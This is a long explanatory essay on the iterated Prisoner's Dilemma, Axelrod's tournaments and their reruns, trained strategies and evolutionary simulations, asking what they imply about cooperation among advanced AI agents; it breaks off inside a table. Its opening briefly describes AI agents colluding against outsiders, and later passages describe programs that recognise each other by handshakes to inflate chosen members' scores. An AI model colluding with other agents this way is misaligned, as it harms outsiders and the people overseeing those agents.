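# What repeated-game tournaments, evolutionary simulations and multi-agent learning show about cooperation among advanced AI agents

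## The games and the question put to them

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each gains by exploiting the other, but both lose if both do so. Since the 1950s, game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have treated it as the simplest model of a clash between private and common interest. Since 1980, researchers have had computer programs play it and larger games built on the same clash, and have recorded which programs cooperate, with whom and under what conditions. People who worry about advanced AI often cite the results as evidence about whether AI systems far more capable than these programs, acting for different owners, would cooperate or fight.

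Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents share a goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that outsiders do not want, as between sellers in a market. Getting each system to do exactly what its owner wants does not eliminate conflict, because the owners may want incompatible things.

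In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the points one player earns for each pair of choices, and the other player is scored by the same rule.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

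Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The usual values are 5, 3, 1 and 0 because the political scientist Robert Axelrod used them in his computer tournaments. They also appear in *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*, part of the manual for the Axelrod software library, which runs such tournaments.

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting pays more either way, so two players who each want as many points as possible both defect, and each gets 1 point when both could have had 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reach this conclusion, not how the other player reasons. On the standard account of rational choice, then, extra intelligence doesn't help in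 a single round, because a more intelligent player would also defect.

Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the single round, meaning the only set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 3 points to 5 by defecting. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. Whether an outcome is an equilibrium also depends on which moves the rules allow. If either player can leave the game for a payoff between P and R, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because a player would gain by leaving.

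The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of their report that this was not evidence against defecting in a single round, because a hundred rounds between the same two people are a different game.

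### Repeating the game

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet many times and can react to past moves. A strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history. Always Defect and Always Cooperate ignore the history. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Researchers usually require that 2R exceed T + S (here 6 against 5), so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

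Whether players cooperate depends partly on whether they know when the game will end. If both know that round 100 is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting in it, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With a fixed and known end, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986, *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*). In long games, real people rarely behave like this until the last few rounds. One explanation is that the argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is equally certain, and so on. A player who sees even a slight chance of facing Tit for Tat may have good reason to cooperate until near the end.

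Most studies avoid the problem by ending the game at random. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability and written δ (delta). The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or two rounds when δ is 1/2 and ten when it is 0.9. The same mathematics describes an endless game between players who value each round a little less than the one before it, which is why theorists describe players with a high δ as patient.

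When is Tit for Tat the best reply to Tit for Tat? Two such players cooperate throughout, and each expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who switches to Always Defect collects T once and P from then on, for an expected total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying with Tit for Tat is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 1/2.

The switch gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. It breaks even at a delta of 1/2, where the players can expect one more round on average.

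There is a subtler way to cheat. A player can defect, accept the retaliation while cooperating, defect again once Tit for Tat has returned to cooperation, and carry on alternating. The payoffs run T, S, T, S, with an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Tit for Tat does at least as well if

R(1 + δ) ≥ T + δS, which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Here each defection gains 2 points and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one. No other deviation needs checking, because Tit for Tat responds only to the last move. Its opponent is therefore always in one of two positions, having just cooperated or having just defected, and a move that is best in one position is best whenever that position recurs. The only strategies left to compare are always cooperating, always defecting and alternating.

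| Expected points against Tit for Tat | δ = 1/2 | δ = 2/3 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 6 | 9 | 30 |
| Always Defect | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Alternating | 6.7 | 9 | 26.3 |

With the usual payoffs, two Tit for Tat players are in equilibrium when delta is at least 2/3. For two Grim players the threshold is only 1/2, because Grim never cooperates again after a defection, so alternating between defection and cooperation gains nothing against it. Other payoffs change these thresholds. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment that pairs people with AI players, the continuation probability is 0.8, well above the 0.35 at which Grim can sustain cooperation.

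### The folk theorem

Always Defect, however, is a best reply to itself at every delta, because cooperating against a player who always defects earns 0 points per round instead of 1. So when delta is 0.9, the game has at least two equilibria, one worth 30 points to each player and one worth 10.

The repeated game has many more equilibria. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, states that if the players are patient enough, any achievable pair of average payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could secure against the most hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that floor is 1 point a round, which a player can always secure by defecting. The basic proof starts with a pattern of moves that yields the chosen averages. Both players follow it for as long as both have done so, and if one departs from it,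 the other defects from then on. With delta close enough to 1, the loss from endless punishment outweighs any gain from departing. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stronger version for two players, in which carrying out the punishment is also in the punisher's interest.

Some of these equilibria look odd. Two players could cooperate in every third round and defect in the other two, averaging 1.67 points each, with the threat of getting only 1 keeping both to the pattern. Or one player could always cooperate while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting. The exploiter then averages 4 points and the victim 1.5, which the victim accepts because refusing would bring only 1. Mutual cooperation can take up any fraction of the rounds, from none to all.

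The theorem shows that a high delta makes cooperation possible, but not that more far-sighted agents will cooperate more, because permanent defection remains exactly as stable as before. A known end doesn't narrow the range of possible outcomes either, once the players have small doubts about each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that varying the kind of irrationality the players suspect restores the whole range in a long finite game, however small the suspicion.

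Economists have complained for decades that repeated games have too many equilibria. Jean Tirole called them "an embarrassment of riches", a phrase quoted in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016). Theorists have tried to narrow them down by adding further requirements, but different requirements lead to different predictions. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reviews these attempts and cites one analysis in which only Always Defect survives in the long run and another that points towards cooperation among very patient players. People turned to tournaments and simulations in large part because theory alone does not settle which outcome to expect. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) notes that Tit for Tat and Always Defect are both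 equilibria, and introduces Axelrod's contests as a way to find out whether there is a best way to play overall by letting programs compete.

### What can tip the outcome

The most obvious influence is population composition, meaning which strategies are present and in what proportions. Its effect is easy to work out for a large population that contains only Tit for Tat and Always Defect, with players meeting at random. At a delta of 0.9, Tit for Tat earns 30 points against itself and 9 against Always Defect, while Always Defect earns 14 against Tit for Tat and 10 against itself. Tit for Tat therefore earns more on average once it makes up more than 1/17 of the population, about 6 percent. At a delta of 2/3, it needs more than a third. A report that one strategy "beat" the other therefore means little without the proportions and the delta.

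Much the same holds for a single player who does not know what kind of opponent they face. Dal Bó and Fréchette use a criterion called risk dominance. Cooperation is risk dominant if Grim is the best reply to an opponent equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect. With the usual payoffs, delta must be at least 3/5 to meet this criterion, while Grim becomes an equilibrium at 1/2. Between those values, cooperation can last if both players expect it, but a player with no idea what to expect should defect.

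Noise is a small chance that a player's intended move flips to the other one, and a single flip can disrupt cooperation for many rounds. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they then take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the cycle. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. When delta is above 2/3, the injured player would have done better to overlook the accidental defection. A strategy that is in equilibrium with itself when no one makes mistakes may therefore do poorly when mistakes occur.

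How the players learn also affects the outcome. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more of it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs this way in a shared environment, each on its own reward. The simplest method is to let each program treat the others as part of its surroundings. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* that this works while the others' behaviour is fixed, as Tit for Tat's was in the calculation above, but fails when the others are learning too, because the surroundings then change in response to what each program does. Garrido-Merchán also notes that independent learners with some randomness in their choices tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest reward for everybody. If so,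 an experiment can end in defection because of the training method, even where cooperation was available and would have given every agent a higher reward.

### When a result counts as evidence

All this makes it hard to know what a cooperation rate measures. A result is evidence about far more capable agents only if it would probably have been different if those agents had different dispositions. Whether advanced AI systems will reliably cooperate with each other or fight, the game theorists who sent programs to Axelrod around 1980 would have written the same programs, and those programs would have earned the same scores. The ranking alone therefore cannot help anyone predict which will happen. To bear on the question, a study needs some link between its agents and future ones, such as a shared training method or a shared source of habits, and that link has to be what produced the result.

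The calculations with delta apply, in a sense, to players of any ability, as long as the players pursue their payoffs and the payoffs are as described. But these calculations allow almost any outcome. An experiment picks out one, and this may be because of the opponents, payoffs, noise or learning rule the experimenter happened to choose.

It also matters whether a test measures what an agent can do or what it tends to do. The prompts in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) include a plan for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the language model keeps cooperating, answers an exploitative defection with a three-round routine of retaliation and forgiveness, and then resumes cooperating. The paper tests whether the model can carry out such a plan once it has favourable beliefs about its partner. That is worth testing, but both a model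 inclined to cooperate and one inclined to exploit its partners could pass.

Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. The evidence so far comes from tournaments between hand-written programs, evolutionary simulations in which successful strategies spread, experiments with game-playing agents and pricing algorithms that learn from reward, and games between language models. Researchers check the predictions against the behaviour of people and animals.

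## Axelrod's computer tournaments and their replication

In 1979 Axelrod invited researchers who had published on the Prisoner's Dilemma to send him programs to play the repeated game. He thought existing research did little to help anyone play it well, and he hoped a contest would help more. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a "primer" for players.

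Each of the fourteen entries played exactly 200 rounds against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program named RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated earned 600 points each, and two that always defected earned 200 each. The entry with the highest average score over its 15 matches won, with no bonus for outscoring a particular opponent.

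The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, which won with an average of 504 points per match. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500. Over all 15 matches, the two programs' totals of about 7,500 points differed by only 61.

The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that does not defect first. Two of them made an exception at the end of the match, since entrants knew that round 200 was the last. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 points against Tit for Tat's 595, which is exactly what 198 rounds of mutual cooperation and two closing defections produce. Stein and Rapoport's program did the same.

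The eight nice programs did well because they earned about 600 points each when they played one another, which was more than half of their matches. The weakest of them averaged 472 points, while the best of the other entries averaged 401. Joss, one of those other entries, shows why they did worse. It copied the opponent's last move, as Tit for Tat does, but occasionally defected without provocation. Each of these defections set off a round of retaliation when it played Tit for Tat, and the match decayed into mutual defection. Joss scored 230 points and Tit for Tat 225, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

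*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second contest, open to readers of computer hobbyist magazines as well as academics. The 62 entrants could study the first round's results before designing their programs, and RANDOM brought the field to 63. Entrants did not know how long a match would last, only that it had a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move. This gives a continuation probability of about 0.997 and a median length of 200 rounds. Axelrod drew five actual match lengths, averaging 151 rounds, and used them for every pair. Anatol Rapoport entered Tit for Tat again, and it won again.

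Axelrod credited Tit for Tat's success to several properties. It is nice, so it avoids needless fights, and it retaliates at once, so opponents cannot gain for long by exploiting it. It also forgives, cooperating again as soon as the opponent does, and it is simple enough for an opponent to work out. It is also not envious. It can never outscore the player it faces, because it defects only after the other has defected. It also never finishes more than 5 points behind, because it answers every defection with one of its own unless the opponent defects on the last move. Axelrod turned these properties into advice: don't be envious, don't be the first to defect, reciprocate both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. He also drew on an evolutionary simulation with the same entries and on the history of trench warfare.

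### Kingmakers and the choice of format

The order of the eight nice programs depended largely on two entries that finished below them, by Graaskamp and by Downing. Axelrod called these two "kingmakers". *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprinted the full table of scores. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) In a round-robin, where every program plays every other, removing an entry doesn't change the other matches, so anyone can use the table to recompute the averages without it. The last column below gives the averages without either kingmaker.

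| Program | Average in the contest | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Average without these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 504 | 597 | 597 | 490 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 310 | 601 | 507 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 433 | 158 | 515 |
| Grofman | 482 | 376 | 309 | 504 |
| Shubik | 481 | 348 | 271 | 507 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 478 | 319 | 200 | 511 |
| Friedman | 473 | 307 | 207 | 507 |
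| Davis | 472 | 307 | 194 | 506 |

Without Graaskamp's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi's would have won by 514 points to 498. Without Downing's, Nydegger's would have won by 509 to 498. With both removed, Tit for Tat would have come last of the eight.

Downing's program tried to learn how its opponent responded to its moves and then choose whatever would score the most points. Its starting assumptions made it defect in the first two rounds. Tit for Tat answered with two defections, Downing's program learned that defecting scored poorly, and the two cooperated for the remaining 197 rounds. That sequence gives each side 597 points, the score in the table. Friedman's entry, Grim, never returned to cooperation against Downing's program and finished with 207.

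Forgiveness therefore won Tit for Tat several hundred points, but it did worse than Grim against RANDOM. Tit for Tat earned 441 points in that match, while Grim earned 598 by defecting permanently against an opponent that would never respond anyway. Two entries in the contest happened to reward patience with a troublesome partner, and their effect outweighed that of the entries that rewarded giving up on an unresponsive one. A different mix of entries would have produced a different winner, and there is no reason to treat the 1979 mix as a natural standard.

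Rapoport and colleagues also changed the format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings, using the original scores. Tit for Tat reached the final most often, in 42 percent of cases, but won only 11 percent of the tournaments. The two programs that defected at the end of the match won more often, with Tideman and Chieruzzi's winning 30 percent and Stein and Rapoport's 25 percent. The finalists were usually three nice programs that had cooperated almost throughout, so a few points from the last two rounds could decide the winner. In one example that Rapoport and colleagues worked through, Tit for Tat lost the final by about a point.

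They then ranked the programs by the number of opponents each had outscored. Tit for Tat came last with no wins, because it can never outscore an opponent. Across all the programs, points and wins had no detectable relation (a rank correlation of −0.10, where 1 would mean identical orders and −1 opposite ones). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was clearly negative, at −0.45.

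The result by wins is less damaging than it sounds, because Always Defect can never lose a match and a ranking by wins therefore favours a program that leaves both players with low scores. Points are the right measure unless players only want to finish ahead of each other, in which case they have nothing to gain from cooperating and are not really in a Prisoner's Dilemma. No tournament can settle whether future AI systems would care about absolute or relative success.

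Changing the payoffs can also change which strategy wins, as it did in a series of simulated tournaments by Kretz that Rapoport and colleagues cite. They conjecture, but did not test, that Tit for Tat might not win if a player lost 200 points each time it was exploited and steady cooperation earned only 1 point a round, since one defection would then wipe out the gains of a whole match.

### Running the second tournament again

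For decades nobody could check the original results directly. The source code of the first tournament is lost. The Fortran programs submitted to the second survive on a University of Michigan web page, but the final code that ran the contest does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the old programs to compile on modern machines and connected them to the Axelrod software library. This avoided the errors that rewriting the strategies from descriptions could have introduced.

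Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times. Axelrod's account lists only four of the five match lengths, but they worked out the fifth from the average it gives. They used the same lengths in every run, so the results differed only because some programs make random choices. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's entry, which had come third in 1980, won about 31 percent. Seven other programs won the rest. Axelrod ran the contest once. Tit for Tat was the most likely winner, but another of the 63 programs would have won more than a third of the time.

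Borufsen's program is Tit for Tat with extra rules for escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether the opponent seems random or mostly hostile, and if so, it starts defecting. If it had won in 1980, people might have concluded that reciprocity needs some cleverness.

Most of the original ranking held up. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, usually by one to three positions. The largest change near the top was the fall of Danny Champion's entry from second place to twelfth. The program counted how often the opponent had cooperated, but because of a bug it did not reset the count at the start of a match, so the count could carry over from one opponent to the next. Knight and colleagues corrected the bug and do not know whether it affected the published results. The top programs' scores were so close that the fall of ten places reflects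 only a small difference in points. Tit for Tat averaged 2.88 points a round, Borufsen's program 2.86 and Champion's, in twelfth place, 2.79.

The rerun also shows that Tit for Tat faced mostly cooperative opponents. Averaged over all matches, programs cooperated in 75 percent of rounds, and only those at the very bottom of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the entrants had read that Tit for Tat won the first contest, and many wrote programs that resembled it or got along with programs like it. Tit for Tat's second victory therefore does not independently confirm its first.

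The field was also less varied than one would expect from 63 entries. Axelrod had found that programs' scores against just five opponents accounted for 98 percent of the variation in their overall averages. In the rerun, the same five opponents accounted for 96 percent.

### More entrants, and mistakes

Knight and colleagues tested how additional entries would have changed the original contest. They took the 209 strategies in the Axelrod library that were not in it and computed the result of adding every possible set of one, two, three or four of them, nearly 79 million tournaments in all. They averaged each pairing over 250 repetitions, so the percentages below are shares of the sets of added strategies, not of repeated runs, and are not comparable with the 63 percent above.

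| Newcomers added | Tit for Tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

None of the 209 newcomers won when added alone to the original field, although they included powerful strategies that later researchers had developed by machine. Knight and colleagues conclude that Tit for Tat is hard to dislodge as long as most of the field comes from the original contest. But Tit for Tat lost first place in 32 of the 209 cases, each time to another original program, and in 31 of them to Borufsen's. In these cases the newcomer changed the winner without coming close to winning, as Graaskamp's and Downing's programs had done in the first contest.

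Entrants can deliberately influence a tournament's results by supplying many of its players. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) describes how a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs in the twentieth-anniversary tournament in 2004, which allowed multiple entries. The programs recognised one another from their moves and colluded to raise the scores of chosen members. Three of the team's programs took the top places.

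The results changed when Knight and colleagues put all 272 strategies into one tournament. The highest-placed original entry, Borufsen's program, came 16th, and 11 of the 15 strategies above it were machine-trained. Average cooperation fell to 63 percent. The leading strategies cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker opponents, contrary to Axelrod's advice.

Noise changed the ranking even without new entrants. Knight and colleagues reran the original field with 1 percent noise, which means about three accidental moves by the two players combined in a match of average length. The cooperation rate fell from 75 to 65 percent, several entries from the middle of the ranking moved to the top, and some former leaders fell. Borufsen's program came tenth, still ahead of Tit for Tat. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of rounds, a little below the average, while Tit for Tat cooperated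 in 70 percent.

In a long match, noise lowers the scores of two Tit for Tat players by more than a single cycle of retaliation would suggest, because the accident that ends the cycle is as likely to leave them both defecting as both cooperating. If the match goes on long enough, the players spend equal time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, the same as two players who choose each move by tossing a coin.

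Knight and colleagues note that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the 1980 entrants were writing for a game without errors and might have added more forgiveness if they had expected them. A few seem to have built in useful safeguards anyway. These brought no advantage in a friendly tournament without errors, but they helped once mistakes were possible. In the 272-strategy field, the best original entry came 5th with 1 percent noise and 3rd with 5 percent.

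### Strategies trained to win

The machine-trained strategies at the top of the large tournament came from *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). Of the tournament studies, this one bears most directly on AI, because a search for higher scores determined how the players behaved and no author decided in advance whether they should be nice.

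Harper and colleagues began with general templates that could represent many strategies. One was a lookup table, whose most successful version listed a move for each of the 64 possible combinations of the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's latest two moves and the player's own latest two. Other templates were small neural networks and finite state machines, which move between a limited number of internal states during a match. An evolutionary algorithm then filled in the details. It scored 40 candidates against more than 170 known strategies, kept the best ten, made altered and recombined copies of them, and by default repeated this for 500 generations. For one template the researchers used a different search method. They call the whole procedure reinforcement learning, though it selected among complete strategies and did not adjust a single player's behaviour during play.

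They tested the trained strategies in a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds to a match, and repeated it 50,000 times. Trained strategies took the top eleven places, and Tit for Tat never won a tournament. The best strategy was a lookup table that averaged 2.96 points a round and never finished below eighth.

The leading strategies did not defect first. They reached full cooperation with other strong players, retaliated quickly, and exploited weaker strategies that tried to defect. They also won few individual matches. The best lookup table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while Always Defect outscored about 162 but had a poor total score. Extortion strategies, which fix their own surplus at a chosen multiple of the opponent's, also won many matches but earned few points. The search thus produced strategies that followed part of Axelrod's advice, although that advice was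 not built into it.

This result is a reason to expect cooperation from systems trained to maximise their own reward only if their training opponents punish exploitation. Harper and colleagues suggest that the search may have avoided extortion because several strategies in the training collection retaliated harshly. Candidates that tried to exploit them lost points and were eliminated. If most of the collection had rarely retaliated, the same search for points would have favoured exploitation. The trained strategies also faced largely the same opponents in the tournament as in training, so their success there is weak evidence of how they would treat unfamiliar ones.

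The same kind of learning machinery produced quite different behaviour when Harper and colleagues changed what it was rewarded for. They also trained some strategies to take over a simulated population, where the aim is to replace the others and not just to score well. Two of these learned a "handshake", a fixed sequence of opening moves by which copies of the same strategy can recognise each other. They were among the strategies that outscored the most opponents, but they ranked well below the top on points.

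Harper and colleagues also ran the tournament with 5 percent noise. DBS (Desired Belief Strategy), a strategy written by people, won at least three times out of four. It models the opponent's behavior to judge whether an unexpected defection was an accident or a change of policy. Two strategies trained with noise came next. The errors lowered everyone's scores. DBS averaged 2.57 points a round, while the winner without noise averaged 2.96. Although DBS was designed to handle mistakes, its success depended on how common they were, and it did not win at 1 percent noise. Strategies trained with noise also did well in tournaments without it, but they finished behind some strategies trained without noise.

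### Axelrod's advice, revised

Even a large tournament has only one list of entrants, so Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, drew about 11,400 random fields of 3 to 195 players from a pool of 195 strategies. Each field played four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one with a random ending, and one with both noise and a random ending. This produced about 45,600 tournaments. Most of the analysis leaves out those in which the chance of an error or of the match ending was above 10 percent.

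No strategy did well in all four types of tournament. Trained strategies took ten of the top 15 places in the standard tournaments. Glynatsi and Knight reported in the earlier version of the study that Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down in these tournaments. In the noisy tournaments, DBS had the best typical rank, followed by two strategies trained with errors.

Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for features that successful strategies shared, and rewrote Axelrod's advice.

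| Axelrod's advice | Revised advice |
|---|---|
| Do not be envious | Be a little envious |
| Do not be the first to defect | Do not be the first to defect if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous where there is noise |
| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| (no equivalent) | Adapt to the environment, and cooperate about as often as the others do |

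The last item helps explain the original results. In most types of tournament, winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their field. Tit for Tat gets close to that average by copying whoever it meets, and without noise it is rarely exploited. On this account, a rule that remembers only one move did well because it matched the behavior of the other players, which was cooperative in Axelrod's second tournament.

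Noise also reversed the relation between cooperation and success. Strategies that cooperated more tended to rank higher in standard tournaments (a correlation of 0.32 between cooperation and better placing) but lower in tournaments with up to 10 percent noise (a correlation of −0.30).

The revised list should be read with care because it rests on correlations, and a strategy's cooperation rate depends partly on how its opponents treat it. A player who cooperated in 70 percent of rounds regardless of what the others did would not gain what Tit for Tat gains by responding to them. The advice to be generous under noise also has less support than it seems to. When Glynatsi and colleagues estimated the effects of several features together, cooperating after being exploited was associated with a worse rank in every type of tournament, though the effect was much smaller with noise. The case for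 generosity rests more on the winners of noisy tournaments, who often forgave about half of the defections against them.

### What survives the criticism

Defenders of Axelrod can accept most of this. No one who has looked at the later tournaments still thinks Tit for Tat is the best strategy everywhere. The more durable claim is that a player does well by not defecting first, answering defection, and being ready to cooperate again, and much of the evidence against Tit for Tat supports it. In the two-stage tournaments of Rapoport and colleagues, Tit for Tat won only 11 percent of the time, but nice programs, meaning those that never defect first, won 99.7 percent of the time. Tit for Tat's closest rival in the 2025 rerun also reciprocated, but more carefully.

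Knight and colleagues also added strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin, including extortion strategies, to the original field. Two generous relatives of Tit for Tat came first and third, Borufsen's program came second, and Tit for Tat came fourth. Even in the 272-strategy tournament, Omega Tit for Tat, a variant that breaks out of cycles of retaliation, came third. The strategies found by a search that selected only for points did not defect first either.

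However, these successes came in tournaments with many players who would retaliate and many who would return cooperation, where most matches were long and nearly all were free of errors. Match length alone can reverse the result. Glynatsi and Knight ran tournaments in which the chance of a match ending after each round ranged from 0 to 1, so matches in about half of them averaged fewer than two rounds. Across this whole range, Always Defect had the second-best typical rank of all 195 strategies. Similar strategies dominated once the chance of ending reached about 10 percent, or an average of roughly ten rounds per match.

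At that length, two Tit for Tat players are still in equilibrium, since the continuation probability of 0.9 is well above the 2/3 they need. But that threshold assumes that each faces a partner who reciprocates. In a mixed field, a nice player first has to find out which opponents reciprocate, and every defector exploits it at least once in the process. Ten rounds may be too few to recover the lost points.

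## Evolutionary simulations and the search for a stable strategy

Evolutionary simulations avoid the problem of choosing a tournament's entrants by making strategies that score well more common. Each strategy then increasingly plays against those that have succeeded so far, including copies of itself. If no newcomer could displace a particular strategy, that would be a better reason than a tournament win to expect agents that copy or learn from one another to use it.

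All such simulations repeat three steps: the players play, the more successful strategies gain copies, and now and then a new strategy appears. One of the simplest versions is the Moran process, borrowed from genetics, which keeps the population at a fixed size, N. In each cycle, every player plays a match against every other. The program then picks one player to copy, with probability proportional to its total score, and one to remove, with every player equally likely to be chosen. The copy replaces the removed player. In versions with mutation, the copy occasionally gets a different strategy.

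Without mutation, one strategy eventually fills the whole population. The chance that a single newcomer's strategy does this is its fixation probability. In a population of N, a newcomer that always scored the same as everybody else would have a fixation probability of 1/N, so selection favours a newcomer whose probability is higher than that.

Suppose one Tit for Tat player joins nine that always defect, and each match lasts ten rounds. Tit for Tat earns 9 points from each defector, 81 in all. Each defector earns 14 points from Tit for Tat and 10 from each of the other eight defectors, 94 in all, so the newcomer starts at a disadvantage. But if luck gives it a single copy, each of the two Tit for Tat players earns 30 + 8 × 9 = 102 points and each defector only 2 × 14 + 7 × 10 = 98. From then on selection favours Tit for Tat. Writing fᵢ for a newcomer's total score when there are i of them,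 and gᵢ for the total score of each of the others, the fixation probability is

1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + g₁g₂/f₁f₂ + … + g₁g₂…g₉/f₁f₂…f₉),

which comes to 0.17 here, compared with 0.10 for a newcomer with no advantage. A single defector among nine Tit for Tat players takes over with a probability of only 0.007.

In very large populations such luck averages out, so researchers use the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its average score and the population's.

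### Axelrod's evolving strategies

Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reported one of the earliest of these simulations. Each strategy was a string of 70 Cs and Ds. Sixty-four of the letters specified the move to make after each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history to start from. This allows 2⁷⁰ strategies, about 10²¹, far too many to try one by one.

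Axelrod started with 20 random strings. At first they played 151-round matches against eight programs he had chosen to represent the field of his second tournament, not against each other. A string with an average score mated once, a string one standard deviation above the average mated twice, and a string one standard deviation below it did not mate. Offspring combined pieces of two parents' strings, with an occasional random change.

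After 50 generations, the typical string scored about as well as Tit for Tat and made the same move 95 percent of the time. In 11 of the 40 runs, the typical string did substantially better by breaking Axelrod's rule against defecting first. These strings defected on the opening move and used the reply to identify the opponent. They then cooperated with opponents that could not be exploited and kept exploiting the one that could. Axelrod doubted that they would succeed elsewhere, because in a population that changed with its members' scores, they would eliminate the strategies they exploited.

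He then made the 20 strings play each other, so that the environment changed as they evolved. In ten such runs, cooperation first declined, because few strings responded to it and defection is the best reply to an unresponsive player. After ten or twenty generations, strings that reciprocated began to spread, because they did very well with one another and lost little to defectors. Cooperation recovered. Reciprocity had thus evolved from random strings, without any strategies supplied by game theorists. But according to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod's simulations also produced cycles in which cooperation collapsed into defection and reciprocating strategies then took over again, even though he ran them for only 50 to 150 generations.

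### Mistakes and longer runs

In the early 1990s the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied populations of strategies that choose their moves probabilistically. They found that Tit for Tat can help cooperation emerge in a varied population but is not the best strategy once cooperation is common and players make mistakes. Two alternatives associated with their work are Generous Tit for Tat, which returns cooperation but sometimes forgives a defection, and win-stay lose-shift, which repeats its last move if that move earned T or R and changes it after P or S.

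Both are memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) describes such a strategy by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

| Chance of cooperating after | Both cooperated | Only the other defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
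|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

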